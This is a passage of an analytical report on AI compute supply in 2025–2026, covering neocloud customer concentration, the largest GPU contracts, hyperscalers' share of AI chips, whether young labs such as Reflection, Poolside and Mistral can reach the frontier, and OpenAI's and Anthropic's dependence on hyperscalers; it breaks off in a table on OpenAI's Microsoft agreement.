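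Revenue shares probably understate the largest customers' share of the chips, because buyers on short contracts pay much more per megawatt. If CoreWeave's two largest customers pay half as much per megawatt as the rest, their 54% of revenue corresponds to about 70% of the power.

Not all the customers below 10% of revenue are small. One that made up 9.9% of CoreWeave's revenue in the latest quarter would be spending about $1.4 billion a year. A customer below 10% could also be a very large one whose contract has only just begun. In March 2026, one customer accounted for 22% of CoreWeave's accounts receivable but less than 10% of the quarter's revenue. CoreWeave often bills customers before it delivers the service, which would explain the difference.

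CoreWeave earned 98% of its revenue in the latest quarter from committed contracts, which can be short. Customers renting on demand, without a commitment, accounted for the other 2%, or about $73 million.

CoreWeave expects a few customers to keep dominating its business because their contracts are long. At the end of March 2026, it had $98.8 billion of signed work still to deliver. It expected to earn 36% of that within two years, another 39% in the following two years, and the remaining quarter between 2030 and 2033. The large customers have already reserved a good part of the capacity CoreWeave will run at the end of the decade.

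### The largest contracts

The table lists the biggest contracts by final user, as far as anyone has identified one. Where it lists Microsoft, the final user may be one of Microsoft's customers, because Microsoft resells some of the capacity it rents.

| Last named user | Supplier | Value | Power | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | CoreWeave | Up to $14.2 billion, plus up to about $21 billion signed in March 2026 | – | Newest capacity runs to December 2032 |
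| Meta | Crusoe | – | About 1.6 GW | – |
| Meta | Nebius | About $3 billion, and a later deal that includes a $15 billion option | – | 5 years for the first deal |
| Microsoft | Nebius | $17.4 billion, expandable to $19.4 billion | 100 MW in the first stage | – |
| Microsoft | IREN | $9.7 billion | 200 MW IT | 5 years |
| Microsoft | Crusoe | – | 900 MW, of which 672 MW IT | – |
| Microsoft | Nscale, in Ward County | – | 234 MW gross at first | – |
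| Microsoft | Lambda | Several billion dollars; exact figure undisclosed | – | Multi-year |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | – | Latest contract runs to May 2031 |
| OpenAI, through Oracle | Crusoe | – | 1.2 GW | 15-year lease |
| Anthropic | Volta | $10 billion | – | 6 years |
| Anthropic | CoreWeave | – | – | Multi-year |

The values for Meta's first CoreWeave contract and OpenAI's total are from CoreWeave (2025), and the value for Meta's first Nebius deal is from Nebius (2025). OpenAI's total combines three contracts worth $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion, according to Technology Magazine's *CoreWeave Becomes the Backbone for Leading AI Developers*. Most of the values are upper limits.

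The published values total about $100 billion for four users, excluding Meta's $15 billion option. Meta accounts for about $38 billion, Microsoft for $29 billion, OpenAI for $22 billion and Anthropic for $10 billion. For comparison, the four contracts that Nebius signed with smaller buyers in the second quarter were worth a little over $4 billion in total.

Crusoe's customers are at least as concentrated as CoreWeave's. Meta has signed for about 1.6 GW at two Crusoe sites, in Childress, Texas, and Warrenton, Missouri, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe* (Stan, 2026). That is almost as much power as CoreWeave had running for all its customers in September. If the figure is gross power, the two sites could hold about 500,000 GB300 GPUs on the cautious estimate used earlier. These sites and the two Abilene campuses account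 for 3.7 GW of named commitments, about three quarters of the 4.9 GW Crusoe says it has under contract. Google has a deal for another Crusoe campus, so the share going to hyperscalers and OpenAI is even higher.

These customers would probably have taken more capacity if it had been available. Nebius's chief executive, Volozh, told shareholders that demand had been overwhelming and that available capacity had limited the size of the first Meta contract (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A smaller lab seeking a large cluster at Nebius that autumn would have competed with Meta for it.

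Anthropic's $10 billion contract with Volta is unusual because Volta had launched only about a week earlier, according to *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that new can apparently become a serious supplier if a leading lab signs first, though it is much harder to imagine a week-old lab buying that much compute. Volta is still a minor supplier for Anthropic. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts the total value of Anthropic's recent deals at over fifty times that of the Volta contract.

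At least one very large buyer is a trading firm rather than an AI developer. Jane Street signed a $6 billion agreement with CoreWeave, according to Particle News, almost as much as the last of OpenAI's three contracts. It could train large models with that much computing power, but would presumably use them to trade.

### Counting each site once

Adding up press releases makes the industry look much larger than it is. Ionic Digital reports that it has leased 323 MW in Ward County to Nscale. Nscale can report the same megawatts as its own contracted power, and Microsoft can include them in the capacity it has secured. Adding the three figures together turns 323 MW into nearly 1 GW.

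The same mistake would be larger at Abilene. Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI can each claim the original campus's 1.2 GW, and adding their claims together would give 3.6 GW, more than twice what CoreWeave has running.

The table leaves out landlords to avoid counting the same capacity twice. Galaxy's Helios campus, for example, has no row because CoreWeave rents it, presumably to serve customers who are already in the table. Dollar figures can also overlap. Fluidstack will pay its rent at Lake Mariner out of what its customers pay for the chips, so adding that rent to Fluidstack's revenue would count some dollars twice.

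Even so, two rows in the table may overlap. If Microsoft passes some of its rented GPUs to OpenAI, then OpenAI uses more capacity than its rows list, and Microsoft uses less.

### Who owns the chips

The contracts cover only the new suppliers, so they don't show how much these companies matter overall. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

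Epoch starts from the sales of the main chip makers (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon) and divides those chips among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations (fast, low-precision arithmetic) they can perform per second. Where the inputs are uncertain, it runs a model many times with different plausible values and reports the median result.

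Epoch AI acknowledges several limitations. It usually counts a chip when the vendor books the sale, which can be months before the chip is switched on. It leaves out chips smuggled into China. Peak arithmetic speed is also only a rough guide to how useful a chip is for a particular job. These limitations seem unlikely to overturn the main result, which would be wrong only if the five companies owned far fewer chips than their spending suggests.

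As the five hyperscalers' share rose, everyone else's fell from 37% to 29%. That group includes Chinese companies and xAI as well as the neoclouds, so the fall doesn't prove that the neoclouds' own share shrank.

CoreWeave seems to have kept pace with growth in the world's AI compute. It had more than 850 MW of active power at the end of 2025, according to *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*. OpenAI was renting 1.9 GW at the time, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If CoreWeave had a similar mix of chips, its 850 MW would be about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or close to 4% of the 20 million that vendors had sold. The same method gives 240,000 for the end of 2024, close to the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave reported to the Senate. Epoch estimates that the world total tripled in 2025, so CoreWeave's share at the end of 2024 was also close to 4%.

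CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, grew extremely fast, but so did everyone else. It would need to outgrow the hyperscalers by a wide margin for years to change who owns most of the world's AI chips.

### Microsoft as a middleman

The hyperscalers own 71% of the chips and rent more from the companies that own the rest. Epoch assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so the 71% excludes the GPUs that IREN runs for Microsoft, even though Microsoft has exclusive use of them for five years.

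Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and one customer, quite possibly Microsoft again, provided 67% in the third quarter of 2025. If Microsoft was using about that share of CoreWeave's chips at the end of 2025, counting those chips as Microsoft's would raise the hyperscalers' share by two or three percentage points, to about 74%. This rough correction covers only CoreWeave. Most of Microsoft's capacity at Nebius, IREN, Nscale and Crusoe came into service later or is still under construction, so the correction for 2026 would be larger.

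Microsoft rents some of this capacity to its own customers. In Ward County, for example, it reserves Nscale's whole cluster, housed in a former bitcoin mine, and can offer it through Azure, its cloud service. A startup that orders GPUs from Azure may run its model there without ever dealing with Nscale. The startup signs a contract with Microsoft, which sets the price and decides who gets GPUs if they run short.

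Under the test of independence used here, that startup needs a hyperscaler's consent, just as it would if Microsoft had built the data center itself. The neocloud has increased the supply of chips, but the startup has no additional company to ask for access to them.

It is unknown how much of its rented capacity Microsoft resells. Epoch says hyperscalers mainly rent their compute to cloud customers, give it to their own AI researchers, or use it to run products such as search and office software, but it can't tell which use is the largest. Even if Microsoft uses a GPU rented from IREN internally, that might free one of its own GPUs for a cloud customer, which has the same effect as reselling the rented one.

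Meta has no comparable cloud business, so for most of its history it rented capacity only for its own use. That may be changing, since in July 2026 it was in talks with Anthropic about a data center lease, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). Meta would presumably be the landlord, because Anthropic owns hardly any data centers. If Meta leases capacity to Anthropic while renting 1.6 GW from Crusoe, some of what Crusoe builds will in effect support Anthropic.

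Resale can also work in a newcomer's favour. CoreWeave has the right to resell some of the capacity that its customers have committed to pay for, so a large customer's unused GPUs can go back on the market. CoreWeave lowers its estimate of future revenue from those contracts to account for possible resale, but doesn't publish how much it resells.

The 71% can also mislead in the other direction, because the hyperscalers own those chips but don't use all of them. They are also the main suppliers of compute to OpenAI and Anthropic. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. The figure is best read as the share of the world's AI chips that a developer would need permission from one of five companies to use.

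### How much the leading developers use

Ownership figures don't show how much compute goes into frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates this separately, and concludes that the five developers that probably have the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Estimated compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of 16 million in operation |
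|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 11% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 4% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together | About 2.4 million | 15% |

The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed the power of the data centers it rents. Epoch checked it against OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and got a similar figure. The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable and rests partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic at 1.4 GW. Google and Meta don't say how they divide their chips between frontier models and other uses, so Epoch assumes that each company's lab gets roughly half.

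The rows total about 36%. Hyperscalers also use their own chips to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which could add as much as five percentage points.

The five developers' share depends on how many chips were running. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table assumes that installation takes three months, which would put about 16 million in operation. If it takes six, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share rises to nearly half. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work, and the evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "under half".

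### What fills the rest

Other work already takes up most of the AI compute that might seem available to anyone building a frontier model, a pool that makes up more than half of the world's total. Meta uses a large share of its GPUs to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook, and Google has similar systems. These systems make a lot of money, so neither company has much reason to give up the chips.

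Other possible users are AI developers below the top tier, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics. Chinese companies also own a substantial number of chips. Epoch doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

This remainder includes the neoclouds' smaller customers. CoreWeave's customers have included IBM and the model developers Cohere and Mistral. w.media's *CoreWeave’s AI-focused strategy drives record US$ 5 billion revenue* (2026) also lists the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway, the security company CrowdStrike and the online marketplace Mercado Libre. Several of these companies train their own models, though mostly for a particular purpose.

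The smaller companies' share of the world's compute must be low. CoreWeave had about 5% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and customers other than its largest provided about a third of its revenue that autumn. If those customers used a third of its chips, together they had less than 2% of the world total, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents. The group probably included OpenAI, a CoreWeave customer since March 2025, so the smaller companies had even less. OpenAI alone had almost seven times as much compute as the whole group.

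The group's share of CoreWeave's revenue has since grown. In the third quarter of 2026, customers that each accounted for less than 10% of revenue together provided 46% of it, or nearly $1.7 billion, compared with at most $450 million a year earlier. Some of that growth came from higher prices, and some may have come from Meta or OpenAI if either was still below 10%. Even if all of the 46% is credited to the group, its many companies together account for less than half of the revenue of one neocloud.

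They also face more competition for new chips. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world total has roughly tripled. In an illustration by Epoch, the two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and keep growing a third faster than the world total. Their share reaches about 27% after one year, doubles in two and a half, and is about 80% after five, though they would probably run out of money or chips first. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. Each would then be using about three times as much power as CoreWeave expects to have running for all its customers.

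## Have they enabled any new developer to reach the frontier?

No young lab that relies on a neocloud or an energy-first developer has released a frontier model so far, though several have trained good models on rented GPUs. One new company, xAI, reached the frontier, but mostly by building its own data centers.

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, offers a usable definition of the frontier. A lab counts if one of its models enters the top five of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. An unreleased model also counts if credible reports and at least one independent expert put it level with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In August 2026, versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held all five places, so the top-five rule would have excluded Google. A model's distance from the leaders therefore matters more here than its exact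 rank.

### Reflection AI

Reflection is a good test case because it is new and well funded, and it rents its GPUs. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in early 2024. It has raised about $4.6 billion, according to FutureSearch. Palazzolo reported in *Why Nvidia Keeps Backing Would-Be Competitors to OpenAI* that Nvidia contributed $800 million of the $2 billion Reflection raised in October 2025.

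Reflection released its first open-weight model, the 501-billion-parameter Beam, in October 2026. Much of the work went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes four weeks of this training on 10,500 GB300 GPUs, during which Beam made more than 100 million attempts. At the hourly rate Google pays SpaceX, the GPU time would have cost about $80 million.

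Beam is far from the frontier. It scores about 17.7 on the latest version of the index, while the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scores 46.5, according to FutureSearch. The comparison is a little unfair, since Reflection called Beam a quick preview and built it to do everyday work cheaply. Reflection reportedly plans a larger model for early 2027.

Reflection's biggest supplier is SpaceX, which owns xAI and supplies Reflection under the short-notice contract described earlier. Reflection also ran Beam's practice tasks on ordinary processors from Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, using up to 883,000 virtual processors at once. By the test of independence, then, a rival and two hyperscalers could each have refused Reflection computing capacity it was using.

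The Nebius contract is more promising. It is worth just over $1 billion and runs through 2029, according to The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026). At $20 million per megawatt-year, that pays for about 14 MW over three and a half years, or roughly 7,000 GB300s. These could repeat Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning in about six weeks. So a neocloud can supply enough GPUs for a model like Beam without involving a hyperscaler or a rival lab, which is the best evidence in the neoclouds' favour.

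Paying for the compute is harder for Reflection. The SpaceX and Nebius contracts together cost about $2.1 billion a year, while FutureSearch's median forecast for Reflection's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million. All the money Reflection has raised would cover the contracts for a little over two years if none of it went to salaries.

Nvidia was in early talks in October to buy Reflection or increase its stake, according to *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026). One option was to take on Reflection's staff and technology without a full purchase, which could avoid a lengthy review.

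### Poolside

Poolside, founded in 2023 to build coding models, tried to secure its own power as well as its GPUs. Its Horizon campus in Texas was planned for a ranch of about half a million acres in the Permian Basin that sits on a lot of natural gas. CoreWeave, which later left the project, had planned to take the first 250 MW and separately agreed to supply a cluster of more than 40,000 GB300 GPUs.

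Poolside then had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a 40,000-GPU cluster due in January. It didn't raise the money in time and lost the cluster, according to a shareholder letter that Gear Live describes. The $2 billion is $50,000 per GPU. IREN paid Dell about $57,000 per GPU for complete servers, so Poolside apparently needed nearly the full price of the hardware before it could start.

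The Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through* reports that investors doubted Poolside could train models as sophisticated as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Talks over a $2 billion funding round, up to half of it from Nvidia, stalled. Poolside also asked Google to commit to 400 MW of the campus, but those talks had gone quiet by April 2026. CoreWeave says the two companies chose different paths. Either way, Poolside had land and gas that many larger companies would have wanted, but it couldn't raise the money to use them.

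Poolside went on to release respectable models anyway. Its Laguna S 2.1 took less than four weeks to train on 4,000 H200 GPUs, according to AI Magazine's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the West’s most capable open-weight model*. At the November 2026 market price of $6.53 an hour for an H200, that training run would cost less than $18 million. The model scored just over 70% and nearly 60% on two tests of coding agents, matching or beating some models that use several times as many parameters per step. Poolside calls it "not yet at the frontier" in The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1*.

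Nvidia later agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion to license its model-building software, offered jobs to 109 of its staff, and invested $1 billion in the remaining company, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*. The founders stayed, and Poolside can still license the software to others. But it plans to pay the $6 billion to its investors, so only the $1 billion is available for compute, enough for about 50 MW for a year.

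The engineers who accept will work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open-weight models. The test of independence treats Nvidia as a chip supplier, not a rival lab. That is getting harder to defend because Nvidia now trains models that compete with those of the labs it funds.

### Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence

Thinking Machines Lab is the only young lab with a plan to use at least a gigawatt of compute. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised about $2 billion in its first round. The lab has since committed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026).

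The plan looks very large for the company. Thinking Machines had about 120 staff when it announced the deal, and had already lost some of its co-founders. By the earlier cautious estimate, a gross gigawatt powers about 205,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, or about 1,700 per employee. At the terms IREN's recent customers accepted, the deposit on a gigawatt would be about seven times what the lab raised in its first round. Nvidia has also invested in the lab, but it would probably have to do much more, or find someone else who will, before all of those chips are running.

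Thinking Machines' open-weight model, Inkling 2 Small, scores about 30.6 on the same index, well above Reflection's Beam but still 16 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lab achieved this before any of the gigawatt arrived, which is to its researchers' credit.

Safe Superintelligence is harder to judge because it had released no model by the end of 2025. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 to build safe superintelligence without selling products along the way. By the end of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion from investors including Alphabet and Nvidia, and Google Cloud had announced that it would supply the lab with TPUs. The lab therefore relies on a hyperscaler for chips and some of its funding, and neoclouds have little to do with its progress.

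Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview that Safe Superintelligence's disadvantage in compute is smaller than it looks, because bigger companies use much of theirs to serve customers. His point is valid but limited. If even a quarter of the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 went to research, OpenAI spent more on research compute that year than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total.

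### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, comes closest to passing the independence part of the test. ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker, supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion that Mistral raised in September 2025. Mistral has rented from CoreWeave, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from banks to fill a data center south of Paris with 13,800 GB300 GPUs. Borrowing to buy its own chips gives Mistral much more control than leasing them from SpaceX would.

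But the site is small. Those GPUs draw about 27 MW, while OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Mistral trained Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. No Mistral model was among the three leading open-weight models that Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed in April, which were all Chinese, and none was in the overall top five in August.

Mistral at least has customers. FutureSearch estimates that Mistral's annualised revenue was roughly $312 million two and a half years after it started, far more than FutureSearch expects from Reflection at the end of 2027. That income helps explain why banks would lend to Mistral. The company seems to have chosen a size it can afford, which keeps it off the frontier.

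### How xAI built Colossus

Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023. Like other young labs, it started by renting compute, and it trained Grok 2 on about 24,000 H100s from Oracle. In July 2024 Musk said that xAI would build its next cluster itself because it needed to move faster than other AI companies to catch up.

xAI says it installed its first 100,000 H100s in 122 days, in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, and the second 100,000 in another 92. Waiting for grid power would have taken longer, so xAI brought in the gas turbines that led to the permit fight described earlier. At about $30,000 each, the first 100,000 chips would have cost about $3 billion before networking and construction.

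xAI's timing was very good. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later, so xAI could match OpenAI's entire 2023 fleet with one building. In July 2025, two years after the company's launch, its Grok 4 model took first place on the Artificial Analysis index.

xAI needed far more money to keep up. It raised about $12 billion from investors in 2024, $10 billion in debt and equity in mid-2025, and $20 billion in January 2026, shortly before SpaceX bought it. The two Colossus sites held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI is aiming for about 1.4 million at Colossus 2 alone.

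To match the compute xAI had at the end of 2025, a new lab would need about 220,000 GB300 GPUs drawing 430 MW. This estimate counts each GB300 as two and a half H100s, roughly the ratio of their peak 8-bit speeds.

| Getting 430 MW of IT power | Needed up front | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Build it, at IREN's costs | Most of $19 billion, unless lenders help | $19 billion plus running costs |
| Rent it for three years at $20 million per megawatt-year | About $6 billion | About $26 billion |

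Renting cuts the initial cash a developer needs by about two thirds, from $19 billion to $6 billion. Neoclouds therefore do help, because a startup could conceivably raise $6 billion but only rarely $19 billion. But $6 billion is still more than Reflection has raised in total, and renting for three years costs more than building.

Musk's other companies gave xAI help that would be hard to buy. CNBC reported in 2024 that he had Nvidia send 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to X and xAI instead. Tesla also supplied batteries to smooth the site's power supply. Investors had already made fortunes backing Musk, so he could raise billions before xAI had much to show, while Poolside's investors wanted proof first.

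Someone with a comparable reputation and fortune could probably repeat Colossus, but an ordinary lab could not. It would also take longer than 122 days, because turbines and transformers now have long waiting lists. xAI had more compute than any of the young labs above, yet it had no model in the top five in August 2026. By then it was renting all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

### Could a neocloud train its own frontier model?

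So far, the neoclouds have mostly bought and built software that helps other people train models, rather than using their GPUs to train their own.

CoreWeave went furthest with acquisitions. In 2025 it bought Weights & Biases, whose software tracks training experiments, and OpenPipe, which trains agents by reinforcement learning. Carroll also lists its purchase of Monolith AI, which applies machine learning to industrial design. Nebius runs open-weight models for customers through a service called Token Factory and bought Eigen AI, a startup that makes models run more efficiently. Nebius also has a research group that publishes tests for coding agents, and many of its engineers came from Yandex, which trained its own large language models. Crusoe sells a similar service for running open-weight models.

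These teams know a lot about keeping large clusters busy, which matters in training. They lack a large group of people who have designed and trained a leading model, the data to train one, and a product that would earn the money back. CoreWeave could hire such a group, but Meta has tried that with far more money, and Epoch AI still describes it as spending heavily to catch up.

Developing its own model would also cost a neocloud more than it appears. If CoreWeave kept 100 MW for this purpose, it would give up about $2 billion a year in revenue at three-year contract prices, or $4 billion at its own short-term price. It is already losing money, and most of its GPUs are committed to the long contracts that secure its loans. OpenAI might also hesitate to sign another contract with a company trying to compete with it.

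Companies have more often moved from AI development into providing compute than the other way around. xAI was a lab before SpaceX began renting out its GPUs, and Poolside split off a separate infrastructure company. A lab can start renting out spare chips within weeks, while a compute provider needs years and a different staff to become a lab.

### National projects

Governments could in principle provide funding that private investors won't. Many want domestic AI capacity, and neoclouds are willing to host it, but most of the large projects so far serve foreign models or companies.

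OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would use a site that Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker were developing near Narvik, in northern Norway. Two months later, Microsoft agreed to rent $6.2 billion of capacity at Narvik. OpenAI also announced a British project with Nscale. These arrangements keep data and some jobs in Norway and Britain, which may be what the governments want, but they don't give either country a frontier developer.

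The Gulf projects are bigger, but their large sites are for American labs. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is building a 1 GW campus that OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain agreed in 2025 to develop a 500 MW site with xAI. Both countries also train their own models, but these are small compared with the American labs' models. Abu Dhabi's K2 Think, from 2025, has 32 billion parameters, and its developers built it on an open model from Alibaba.

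India is the best example of a national project that trains a model from scratch. The government subsidised about 4,000 H100s for Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, through the Indian GPU cloud Yotta. In February 2026, Sarvam released a 105-billion-parameter model trained mainly for Indian languages. The cluster was about as large as the one Poolside used for Laguna S 2.1, so India has added a capable mid-sized developer. Reaching the frontier would take roughly a hundred times as much compute, and no government has given a local lab that much.

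Reflection, an American lab, has an agreement with Shinsegae, a Korean retail group, for a 250 MW "sovereign AI factory" in South Korea. FutureSearch notes that the agreement is only a memorandum and gives no price. If the project goes ahead, the models would still come from Reflection rather than a Korean developer.

### The case that access is widening

A defender of the neoclouds would say that they should be judged by how many developers can train a large language model, not by how many reach the frontier. Five years ago hardly anyone could train one, but a lab with a few thousand rented GPUs can now do it in a month.

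| Model or fleet | GPUs | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 3,000 H200s | 3,000 |
| Laguna S 2.1 (Poolside) | 4,000 H200s | 4,000 |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | 2,048 B300s | 5,000 |
| Beam's reinforcement learning (Reflection) | 10,500 GB300s | 26,000 |
| xAI's two Colossus sites, end of 2025 | – | 550,000 |
| OpenAI for all purposes, end of 2025 | – | 1.7 million |

Nvidia describes how Arcee, a small American startup, trained Trinity Large on those 2,048 GPUs. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token (the fragment of text a model reads or writes at one step), so training and running it takes much less compute than if it used them all. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that limited time and compute made stable training a key concern in the model's design, since a run that failed halfway would have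 been hard to repeat. A few years ago, a company like Arcee probably couldn't have attempted to train such a model.

Labs can also skip pretraining, the most expensive stage, by building on an existing model. Prime Intellect started from a base model by the Chinese lab Z.ai and added large-scale reinforcement learning to make INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-3* that it beat many larger models on mathematics, code and reasoning. The *Thomson Technical Report*, from the information company Thomson Reuters, argues that a wide range of institutions can reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models, with gains comparable to those from several model generations.

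Small models have improved too. Willison (2026) noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. In April the best open-weight models were six points behind GPT-5.5, then the leader. If open models stay that close, a newcomer can rent a modest cluster, start from the best one, and compete on a particular task.

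The market for using models also looks fairly open. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, equivalent to nearly nine providers with equal shares. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

These arguments show that more organisations can build useful models, and neoclouds deserve some credit for that, but they are weaker evidence that new developers can reach the frontier. A lab that starts from someone else's open model depends on that developer continuing to publish, and for now the best open models come from China. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is a giant cloud company, so a small Qwen model isn't a sign that small companies are catching up. Akimitsu's index measures usage, which can be spread across nine providers even if two of them are far ahead.

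The stronger reply is that the largest fleets grow faster than a newcomer's cluster. A capacity of 100 MW was half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2023 and about 5% two years later. It will be about 2% at the end of 2026 if outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for OpenAI are right. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI also leased a campus planned for 10 GW.

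OpenAI uses much of that capacity to serve customers, so these shares exaggerate the gap in training. A single training run can also be surprisingly cheap, as Laguna shows. But leading labs run many experiments before each big run, and a lab that can try fifty ideas at once will usually find the good one before a lab that can try only one. Efficiency gains help both labs, so they let a newcomer catch up only if they help the newcomer more.

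### Power, talent, data and revenue

Neoclouds mainly relieve the shortage of power and working GPUs. How many new labs they can help reach the frontier therefore depends on how much that shortage is holding labs back.

Mistral and Poolside were short of money more than electricity. Even if Mistral were given a finished building with a gigawatt of IT power, it would still need about $29 billion of servers at IREN's prices, more than ninety times its annualised revenue. Poolside had a milder version of this problem. It had a site said to have more than 10 GW of potential power, but the lack of $2 billion was enough to stop it.

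Talent brings in the first few billion dollars. Investors gave Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence large sums because of their founders, before either company had a product. Talent is also easy to lose. A supplier can't take back GPUs under a firm contract, but Nvidia could offer jobs to 109 of Poolside's people in a single deal.

Data is harder to measure from outside. A lab with millions of users learns from what they ask and where its models fail, while a new lab has to create substitute data. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion practice environments, counting its experiments and evaluations. That takes a lot of compute, so a new lab can partly make up for a shortage of data by spending more on processors.

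Revenue seems to matter most after the first funding round or two. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending reportedly doubled to about $6 billion the following quarter. That is more than Reflection has raised since it was founded. A neocloud will sell to either company, but only Anthropic can keep paying at that rate from its revenue.

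## Do they make OpenAI and Anthropic less dependent on hyperscalers?

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for almost any capacity that comes up for rent, but they still depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supplied nearly all of their compute until recently and also compete with them. Neoclouds have reduced this dependence a little. Hyperscalers still supply most of OpenAI's compute, and Anthropic's biggest new supplier is SpaceX, which owns a rival lab.

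### Six kinds of dependence

| Kind | What the supplier controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Whether the lab gets working chips, and when | Amazon's data centers for Anthropic |
| Chips | The hardware that the lab's software runs on | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs |
| Equity | Shares in the lab, and sometimes votes | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI |
| Exclusivity | Whether the lab may buy from anyone else | OpenAI's cloud agreement with Microsoft until 2025 |
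| Distribution | A route to the lab's customers | Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock |
| Credit | Money or guarantees that make construction possible | Google's guarantees for Fluidstack |

Neoclouds mostly help labs by adding capacity. They usually offer Nvidia GPUs, so moving to one is much harder for a lab that has tuned its software to Trainium or TPUs. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building a software layer that assigns work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. That gives Anthropic a wider choice of suppliers than most labs have.

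Neoclouds can do little to reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's dependence on hyperscalers for distribution. Many companies buy the labs' models through a hyperscaler's cloud, which runs them on its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips would raise each lab's compute by roughly 25%. OpenAI gets some of the revenue from those chips but doesn't control how they operate.

Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic, have less control over it than the size of their investments might suggest. They hold non-voting shares, with ownership caps of 12% and 14.99% respectively. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes a structure in which the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust can choose a majority of the board. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Amazon values its holding at $238.7 billion, more than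 twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. Amazon would therefore hurt itself badly if it cut Anthropic off.

### How OpenAI got away from exclusivity

OpenAI's contracts with other suppliers followed a series of concessions by Microsoft.

| Date | Change in the Microsoft agreement | What OpenAI could then do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes the exclusive cloud provider | Train on Azure only |
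| June 2024 | Microsoft extends Azure's AI platform to Oracle's hardware | Use Oracle's chips through Azure |
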